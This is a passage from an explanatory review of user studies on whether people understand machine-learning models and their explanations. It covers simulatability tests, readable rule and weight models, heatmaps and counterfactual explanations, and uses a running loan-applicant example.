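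Prior knowledge can have the same effect as a leak. If a program identifies 90 per cent of birds correctly, a birdwatcher who always names the true species will match its answers 90 per cent of the time without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50 per cent. Bin Rawshan and colleagues relabelled poisonous and edible mushrooms as two numbered types, and Baer and colleagues invented a task that nobody could have prior knowledge of.

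Prior knowledge is also a problem when researchers save money by replacing participants with a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture to predict the original's outputs, and uses its success to estimate how useful explanations would be to people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanations. On several datasets, their predictions matched the tested model's more than 70 per cent of the time, although the tested model was wrong in half the cases. A 70 per cent match requires reproducing at least 40 per cent of the tested model's errors, so including equal numbers of right and wrong answers did not remove the advantage of prior knowledge.

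Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which numbered class beat every real explanation method. Poché and colleagues recommend including this "explanation" as a baseline and testing on more of the model's errors. Hase and colleagues checked their stand-in against two experiments with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as judges. Without a comparison with people, a stand-in's score is weak evidence about human understanding.

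The choice of control group matters too. Hase and Bansal tested the same people on the same cases before and after they saw explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But in the forward test these people had also studied the examples a second time. Colin and colleagues object to designs in which everyone works without explanations first, because practice alone can raise the later scores. They assigned different people to each condition and added a third group, whose heatmaps highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and contained no information about the model. This group shows whether people improve just because a heatmap makes them look harder. Zhang and colleagues controlled for study time by having their control group reread the explanations for 15 minutes, the average length of the other participants' conversations with a chatbot.

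Some precautions can hide real gains. If people cannot look back at the explanations, the test depends partly on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. The study's estimates also had margins of error of about nine points either way, so it could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Tasks that are too easy can also hide gains, because a group that already scores 95 per cent can improve by at most five points.

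### Simplified tasks and real decisions

People in a forward simulation test have to pay attention to the model because their task is to predict it, whereas a loan officer mainly wants to make the right decision and may ignore the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether this difference matters. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Some explanations showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised.

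In the simplified task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar meals.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Those without any AI were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw the AI's recommendation and 74 per cent for those who also saw explanations. The two kinds of explanation led to similar results overall, but when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time if shown similar meals and only 48 per cent if shown lists of ingredients. Yet 63 per cent of people preferred the AI that listed ingredients. The simplified task had not revealed the difference in catching errors, and its results had suggested the opposite preference.

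Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The "actual" task was still fairly artificial, since online workers were judging photographs with little at stake, and the explanations differed slightly between the two tasks. The experiments are good evidence that researchers cannot assume results will carry over from prediction to decisions, but they don't show how often results fail to carry over.

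Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement for explanations. They argue that if explanations cannot help people predict a model in a controlled setting, those explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is plausible when a decision depends on anticipating the model, but less convincing when the task is to catch its errors. Someone who saw that the AI had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries could overrule it without being able to predict its answer for the next plate.

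The obvious remedy is to measure people's final decisions and leave them free to ignore the explanations. Researchers also have to be careful how they observe people. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would have.

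### Which abilities do the tests reach?

A test is valid if it measures what researchers want to know. If understanding consists of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, each test measures only one or two of them, and people can pass most of the tests for the wrong reasons. The table uses the clerk who has memorised every decision and the broker who thinks the bank decides by age as examples.

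| Test | Ability it mainly reaches | Who could pass without understanding the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicting | The broker, if the applicants are typical |
| Counterfactual simulation, predicting the result of a change | Predicting | The clerk |
| Counterfactual simulation, choosing a change | Intervening | The clerk |
| Stating the rule | Explaining | An applicant who repeats the bank's letter |
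| Spotting errors | Assessing | An expert on lending who has never seen the formula |
| Choosing the better model | Assessing | Someone who picks the most sensible-looking explanation |
| Performing better after study | None directly | Someone who learned about borrowers from the examples |
| Self-report | None | Anyone who is overconfident |

Studies usually require participants to recognise what a piece of information stands for before they can take part. Baer and colleagues, for example, excluded people who twice failed a comprehension check. None of the tests in the table measures designing, though few applicants or loan officers would need that ability.

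The best test therefore depends on what the person has to do. Applicant A wants to know what to change, so counterfactual simulation suits her better than predicting decisions on 20 strangers. An auditor has to judge whether the model is fair, so the test should include cases in which it is unfair. Researchers could combine tests for anyone who claims to understand the whole model, since the broker would fail to state the rule and the lending expert would fail to predict unusual decisions. They could also ask about a different pass mark to catch the clerk.

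## Do people understand simple models they can see in full?

The bank could avoid many problems of explanation by using only models that people can read, such as its loan formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that anyone making high-stakes decisions should do the same. The argument assumes that people understand what they can inspect, and experiments only partly support this. People can predict the output of a very short formula well, but a longer one can confuse them, and seeing a formula can make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

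### The case for readable models

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Many companies and researchers build a simpler model that imitates the black box and present it as an explanation. Rudin objects that this imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a person cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10 per cent.

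Even an imitation that matched a model's every prediction could be wrong about how the model made them. American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again after their release. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race could then match COMPAS's predictions and still misdescribe its calculation, which is the same kind of mistake the broker makes in thinking the bank decides by age.

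A readable model is its own explanation, so it cannot misdescribe itself. Rudin also denies that people must give up accuracy to get one, at least when the data consist of facts with plain meanings. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. Another example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are

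- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- any age with more than three earlier offences.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The resulting list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those facts at random, about 73 per cent of the records (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error.

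Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule to require anyone who deploys a black box to prove that no such model exists.

This is a strong argument about faithfulness, but a faithful description can still be hard to understand. Rudin expects people to understand models with few terms mainly because people can handle about seven items at once. That is a reasonable guess, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* itself mentions that experiments with people have produced "sometimes nonintuitive results".

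### Guessing the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four of those experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on a model that estimates apartment prices in New York. The simplest version of the model starts with a fixed amount and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A longer version keeps those two weights and adds six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For nearly all the apartments in the test, both versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

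In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the short or the long version, with its weights visible or hidden, or had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model looked at 12 new ones. For each, they guessed the price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output best, while those who saw the long formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. The long formula takes eight multiplications and a sum, which a person can do in a few minutes with a pencil, so it is simulatable in Lipton's sense. Participants probably did not do this arithmetic, since they received a flat $2.50 for more than twenty apartments. This suggests that simulatability sets an upper limit on how much of a model people can follow, and that how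 much they do follow also depends on how hard they are willing to work.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, an absurd difference. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where prices were divided by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

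In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. Seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People who had just predicted the model's price correctly might also have stuck too closely to it.

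The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the prediction step and warned some of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. As before, people who saw the weights corrected the model less if they had no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Sticking to an earlier prediction cannot fully explain the results, because nobody in this experiment had made one. Distraction fits the results better, although the researchers did not measure what people paid attention to.

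A visible formula can still help people find mistakes. The researchers read the formula, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the strange apartments around that flaw. The participants had the same information, but they were trying to price one apartment after another rather than looking for flaws in the model. An auditor's position is more like the researchers', while a busy loan officer's is more like the participants'.

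### New ideas cost more than extra lines

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of simplicity matter to readers. They wrote sets of rules by hand about which meals or medicines would suit various aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether one would still be right after one fact changed.

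The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times each condition appeared, and the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules). The table gives their estimates of how much each change slowed people who answered correctly.

| Change | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
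| One more term in each result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |
| Judging the effect of a change instead of predicting | 9 to 21 seconds | 14 to 20 seconds |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the burden of new concepts, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. Even so, the result suggests that a designer should not shorten a formula by combining several facts into an invented index, as the bank would if it turned forty account records into one number.

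People were also slower when a combination of conditions had a name and its own definition than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. The difference was about 13 seconds in the medicine experiment and 8 seconds in the meal experiment. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make rules harder to scan.

None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Many of those who failed had probably rushed to collect their payment, but some may have been unable to follow the rules. The response times therefore describe only people who had already shown they could do the task.

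Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found that people's accuracy fell as a model's output took more work to calculate. They asked 1,000 people to calculate the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network, and then to say what it would be after a small change to the input. For the second question, people could see their earlier working but had no boxes for redoing it.

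The researchers measured complexity by the number of operations a computer performs on a given input. In a tree, each question takes three operations, one to look up a value and two to make comparisons, and each path ends with two more. A path with five questions therefore takes 17 operations, and a path with ten takes 32. As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. They did better with trees and logistic regression than with neural networks. The largest networks in the study were too hard for them, though these had only three units in a hidden layer.

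Virgolin and colleagues' survey of mathematical formulas found, as Lage's team did, that the kind of complexity matters as well as the amount, so one number cannot capture everything that makes a model difficult. Slack and colleagues gave their inputs names such as *a* and *b* and took people through the arithmetic line by line, so a right answer did not prove that they understood the model. They acknowledge that passing their test is only a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable.

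### Rules or weights?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people better understand weights, as in the loan formula, or rules, as in the CORELS list. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared the two in 2026 with 340 people, who each completed 40 forward simulations and then 40 counterfactual ones. They report a total of 27,600 trials, slightly more than these figures imply. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part.

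The AI was a neural network that used six attributes to sort wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. Participants saw a simpler model that imitated the network, not the network's own weights. This model was either a linear formula with three or six weights, a decision tree two or three questions deep, or a random mixture of the two. The experiment therefore tested whether people could use simple models that were fully visible, although these models only approximated the network, agreeing with it in 90 per cent of the cases. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In some trials people could see the explanation, and in others they had to remember it.

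For mushrooms, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 per cent of the time when they could see the rules and 65.6 per cent when they could see the weights. For wine, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3 per cent correct) than with rules (63.9 per cent).

The most likely explanation is that weights and trees suit different patterns. A weight expresses a steady relationship, in which each extra unit of alcohol changes the score by the same amount. This worked fairly well for wine, but the mushroom data contained more relationships that were not steady. For example, suppose mushrooms of one type have medium-sized caps, while those of the other have either small or large caps. A single weight on cap size cannot express this, but a tree can separate the medium caps by splitting at two sizes. However, the mushroom tree also had two fewer endpoints than the wine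 tree, so people may have done better with it partly because it was smaller.

Rules were harder to remember than weights. When people could no longer see the rules, their accuracy fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wine. With weights, hiding the formula made no significant difference. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall which attribute comes first, what its threshold is, which branch to take, and then the same for the next question. One student in a preliminary study compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. A mistake like this can send someone down the wrong branch, where everything else they remember is irrelevant. If a path has three attributes and three thresholds, and a person has a 90 per cent chance of recalling each, they get the whole path right only about 53 per cent of the time.

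Someone who forgets an exact weight can still remember that more alcohol counts in favour of a wine. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that, after a few apartments, people who had seen the two-feature formula estimated prices close to the model's before seeing its answer, presumably because they had learned its weights.

The number of weights or questions had no significant effect in the 2026 study, unlike in the apartment experiments. This may be because participants only had to choose between two types, which often takes just a rough impression. Predicting a price requires working out more of the sum.

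### Why changing a decision is harder than predicting it

Participants did much worse when they had to reverse the network's decision by changing one attribute. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules. The difference for mushrooms was not significant.

One reason is that people have to reason backwards. Applicant A can predict the bank's decision by adding up her points, but to change it she must find how far she is from the pass mark, choose a fact to change, and work out by how much. She is one point short and each €10,000 of income adds 3 points, so she needs about €3,333 more. If she chose missed payments, she would need half a payment fewer, which is impossible. Some participants ran into similar limits. One moved alcohol to its lowest possible value, and the decision still did not change.

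Part of the difficulty came from the explanations. Participants had to change the attribute as little as possible, and they succeeded only if the network's decision changed. Someone could follow the visible tree correctly, move a wine just past a threshold, and fail because the network's boundary was elsewhere. In simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that this problem was common. The figure of 26.8 per cent therefore partly measures how badly the tree represented the network's boundary. Lage and colleagues also found that people were less accurate when judging the effect of a change, and the rules in their experiment were exact. Backward reasoning and hypothetical changes thus seem to be hard even with a perfectly faithful explanation.

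### How people use rules and weights

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. They identified seven strategies.

| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Weights | Multiply the important values by their weights and add up the results roughly |
| Predicting | Weights | Judge by eye which attributes are high or low and which way they push the decision |
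| Predicting | Rules | Follow the tree from the top, one threshold at a time |
| Changing | Weights | Calculate the shortfall and divide it by one attribute's weight |
| Changing | Weights | Move an influential attribute until the decision feels likely to change |
| Changing | Rules | Move a value across a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Changing | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

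Few of the students who used weights did the full calculation. One looked only at a mushroom's height and width and the fixed adjustment. Another said that a total close to zero made it hard to decide, and this is where a rough sum is least reliable. Applicant A's score is only one point below the pass mark, so a rough sum could easily give the wrong answer.

The researchers could not see which strategies the 340 online participants used, so they built a computer model of human reasoning and fitted it to each person's answers. The model can forget details and make mistakes, and it chooses strategies by their value:

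value = chance of being right − γ × time needed.

A person with a high γ dislikes spending time and will accept a quicker, less accurate strategy. On average, the model's accuracy at predicting decisions was within about two percentage points of people's. In the wine simulations, judging by eye was right 73.3 per cent of the time. Rough calculation was right only 48.1 per cent of the time, because the large values made mental arithmetic difficult. For mushrooms, calculation did better, at 62.7 per cent against 52.8 per cent for judging by eye. When the simulated people had to change a decision using rules, they repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of trials, although this strategy was the least accurate.

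These figures are useful as hypotheses about why people fail, but they come from simulated people. A different set of strategies might reproduce the same answers just as well.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

The CORELS list meets the strong standard, one of Michie's three for machine learning, because people can read what the program learned. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it would also have to make people better at the task than they would be after studying the examples by themselves.

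Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018. People classified new cases more accurately if they saw both a set of examples and the logical rules a program had learned from them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) then examined whether such rules could be harmful, meaning that people who had seen them scored lower than people who had studied the examples alone.

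Researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands. Each of three islands has three territories, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to recognise it and use what they already know. Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, probably because most adults already played it well.

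A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the concept of a pair, where a player holds two of the three places in a winning line and the third is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you have no pairs but can use the two-move rule.

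The main analysis covered 58 online participants with average scores on a first test, divided into two groups of 29. Both groups studied nine positions and learned which moves were right, but only one group saw the program's rules, in words and pictures. Everyone then took a test with rotated and reflected versions of the original positions.

The rule for winning in one move had no clear effect. The rule for winning in two moves helped, and people who saw it did better than those who learned alone (p = 0.028). For three-move wins, the two groups started with similar scores, but the scores of people who saw the rule fell (p = 0.005) and ended up below those of people who learned alone. The rule was correct, so a false explanation cannot have caused the drop.

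### Two limits on useful rules

Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two bounds, an idea close to Michie's human window. One bound concerns learning the rule. They treat a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be built from certain parts, and estimate the largest search that a group of people can manage as

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

Here p is the number of basic ideas, m is the number of templates for combining them, j is the largest number of conditions in a template, and n is the number of clauses that people in the group can take in. The game has two basic ideas, making a move and counting pairs, and four templates with at most two conditions each. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online participants could manage two clauses and that a small group of university students could manage four. This gives

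4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 possible rules for the online participants, and

4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576 for the students.

The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, so the same formula gives about 34 billion possibilities. The theory predicts that a rule beyond the bound will do harm, because people learn only part of it and apply that part wrongly.

The other bound concerns the effort of using the rule, measured by the number of symbols a person has to process while working through it. A board counts as ten symbols, one for its name and nine for its cells, and finding one legal move from a given position requires processing 34. A rule can help only if it takes less effort than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. The two-move rule meets this condition because counting pairs saves a player from imagining every reply. The one-move rule saves no effort, since its only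 instruction is to make the winning move.

The bounds fit the results partly because the researchers chose the limits of two and four clauses after reading how participants in the same experiments described their strategies. A better test would set the limits first and then predict which rules would harm a new group's performance. The student sample had only 13 people and showed no significant harm. The evidence that correct rules can make people perform worse is therefore real but narrow, since it rests mainly on 58 people and one type of position.

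Participants' written descriptions support the idea that they had learned only part of the rule. Nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves, not even people who had just read one. For two-move wins, nine of the 23 descriptions from students who had seen the rule were good, compared with one of nine from students who had not.

If long rules fail because people cannot take them in all at once, teaching the rules in parts should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with people who had no background in programming. The participants learned to merge two rows of objects already in order of weight, and to sort a jumbled row. Those who learned merging first understood sorting better than those who learned sorting first, and explanations of merging also improved later sorting. Some participants rediscovered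 the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. The order of teaching can therefore matter, though the study doesn't show that it always does. A bank that wanted applicants to follow its formula might try explaining what counts as a missed payment before showing them the weight of −2.

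## Do explanations help people understand models they cannot follow?

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has a million weights. Applicant A can no longer work out why it refused her, so the bank gives her a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the facts that counted most against her. In experiments, such explanations have helped people predict some models but made no measurable difference with others. They tend to help when they point to something readers can recognise and describe, such as snow in the background of a photograph. But many readers can still be unable to predict what a model will do even when the explanation is perfectly accurate.

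### How post-hoc explanations work

Feature attributions score how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. LIME computes these scores by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. For Applicant A, this formula might look like the bank's old one, but it would describe only how the network treats applications close to hers.

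SHAP, another popular method, measures how far each feature moves the output away from an average. For a linear model the calculation is short:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has spent five years in a job, which gives a score of 15 under the old formula. Applicant A scores 9, six points lower. Her income contributes 3 × (3 − 4) = −3, her missed payments −2 × (2 − 1) = −2, and her time in the job 1 × (4 − 5) = −1, so her income looks like the main problem. But if the average applicant earned €30,000, her income would contribute nothing and her missed payments would lower her score the most. The average works like a contrast case, and a reader who doesn't know the average could misread the contributions. In a network, features can also interact, so SHAP has to average each feature's contribution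 over many combinations of the others.

For pictures, attribution methods usually produce a heatmap. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and measures how much the model's score changes. A saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages several such maps made from noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the network's later layers to mark broader regions.

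Anchor, a related method, looks for a rule that almost guarantees the decision. Under the old formula, anyone with an income of €20,000 or less and at least four missed payments would certainly be refused, because their highest possible score is 6 − 8 + 10 = 8. Applicant B would learn from this rule that no length of time in his job would have changed the decision, but he would not learn what would get him the loan.

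Example-based explanations show similar cases. Hase and Bansal built a network that turns each input x into a list of numbers, g(x), and compares it with stored examples, or prototypes. Its similarity to a prototype p is

e^(−‖g(x) − p‖²),

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The network chooses the class with the most similar prototype and shows that prototype to the reader. (Strictly speaking, this is not post-hoc, because the prototypes are part of the model.) The reader still has to work out in what respect the two cases are alike.

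A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Hase and Bansal found such inputs by sampling altered copies of the original, keeping those that reversed the decision, and choosing the one with the fewest changes. For Applicant A, the counterfactual could be the same application with only one missed payment. She learns one way to get the loan, but other changes might work just as well.

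### The early experiments

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used facts such as a person's job to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the networks' outputs about 63 per cent of the time for reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. The table shows the change in their accuracy afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine forward and counterfactual simulation, and the last two combine reviews and incomes.

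| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with asterisks were statistically significant. With 20 estimates, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no explanation worked, so these two gains are only suggestive. Giving students all four explanations at once did not clearly help either.

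Individual reviews suggest why some explanations failed. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its rating after a computer had replaced three words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" were very likely to be positive, which doesn't cover reviews without that word. LIME gave all the changed words tiny weights, which gave students no reason to expect that changing them would make the rating negative. Only seven of 13 answers were right. Like the rule for Applicant B, Anchor's rule gave a condition that was enough for the decision but didn't show what the decision depended on.

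Some students had also struggled to remember the explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a study that alternated training with testing to reduce this problem.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation in randomised experiments where people predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what kind of trees covered a piece of land. The results differed widely between the task people knew more about and the one they knew less about. Where they knew little, many explanations failed to improve their understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty, or their ability to trust it when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. This is discouraging, since people who know little about a subject probably need explanations most.

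### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for experiments on three image classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new ones. The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second told apart two families of plants by their leaves, a task that is hard for non-experts. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds for some of the heatmaps. Asterisks mark those that were significantly better than no heatmap.

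| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Eye-catching areas only, no information about the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82* | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 20 points for huskies and wolves, but none of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters but not what about that part matters. Once someone sees that the classifier relies on snow, they can guess the rule. But both fox species have ears, so someone who sees a fox's ears marked still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters.

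To test this, the researchers measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less the heatmaps helped. This fits the explanation well, but there were only three tasks, and the foxes differed from the others in more than appearance. The researchers chose the two fox species because the classifier made so many mistakes with them, and those mistakes may follow no pattern that a person could learn from 15 pictures.

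Counterfactual pictures can fill part of this gap by showing what changes in a picture when the network's decision changes. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of numbers z and calculates the score w · z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a fixed number. Adding αw to z raises the score by α(w · w), and running the network backwards turns the altered numbers into a new picture. A row of these pictures shows an animal gradually changing as the score moves from one decision to the other.

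The animals, Peeky and Stretchy, were imaginary creatures made of blocks. They differed in the position of their legs, but the researchers had also made colour and block shape correlate somewhat with the type of animal. Participants said whether each of five attributes, including the background and the animal's posture, was relevant to the network. One group saw the counterfactual pictures. Another saw "concepts", which were sets of pictures with highlighted regions that had activated the network in similar ways. The third saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's confidence.

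| Percentage correct | Counterfactual pictures | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |
| Legs | 100 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |

These figures come from the 192 participants whose answers the researchers accepted. The counterfactual pictures helped people notice colour but were no better than the grid overall. Their background colour also shifted slightly along each row, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned this shift wrongly took it to mean that the background mattered. People who saw concepts scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it often covered the whole animal.

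"Irrelevant" may not have been the right answer for the background. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the network's decision flipped in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for block shape, which counted as relevant. Unlike block shape, the background pushed the score in no consistent direction. It was therefore not part of the network's general rule, but by the but-for test it was a cause of some individual decisions. A participant could reasonably have thought the question was about either the general rule or individual decisions.

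*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. It sorts eleven of them by whether explanations improved demonstrated understanding, compared with no explanation. Four report only improvements, three report none, and four report improvements in some cases but not others, depending on the explanation, the data or the test. The list mixes post-hoc explanations with models that people could read in full, and it treats small and large studies alike, so it cannot give an average effect. It does show that results vary within research groups as well as between them, since the same experimenters often found that an explanation worked in one setting and failed in another.

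The choice of test explains some of this. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Arora and colleagues in which a readable model helped people edit a text to change the decision. This benefit had not shown up in forward simulation.

### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

Most researchers who develop explanation methods never test them on people. They measure faithfulness instead, for example by deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and checking how far the model's score falls. Colin and colleagues found that this measure poorly predicted how much a heatmap helped people. In the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, some of the most faithful methods were among the least helpful. But the methods also differed in how cluttered their heatmaps looked, which may have hidden an effect of faithfulness.

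Baer and colleagues separated the two by building explanations whose accuracy they could set exactly. They showed 200 participants curves that rose and fell at random, with a peak for class A or a valley for class B added somewhere along 15 per cent of each curve's length. The added feature was hard to pick out by eye because the random movements were about as large. The heatmap marked a place on the curve but did not show the class, so people had to learn what peaks and valleys meant from feedback on 20 practice curves before the 20 test curves.

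One group saw a heatmap that covered the right stretch of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers moved the heatmap sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same.

| Share of heatmap in the right place | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
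| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps at 70 and 55 per cent than with a perfect one, at 100 per cent. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive because the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of two. Accuracy barely fell further between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They interpret these results as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, below which an explanation stops being useful.

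Alternatively, scores may have stopped falling because they were already close to chance. Guessing gives 50 per cent on average, so the group at 54.4 could lose only about four more points. Even if understanding declined steadily, scores would level off once most people were guessing. The spread of scores suggests that they were, because the lowest group had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, not far above the 11.2 expected from 20 pure guesses. An easier test could settle this where a harder one might not, because people would start further above chance.

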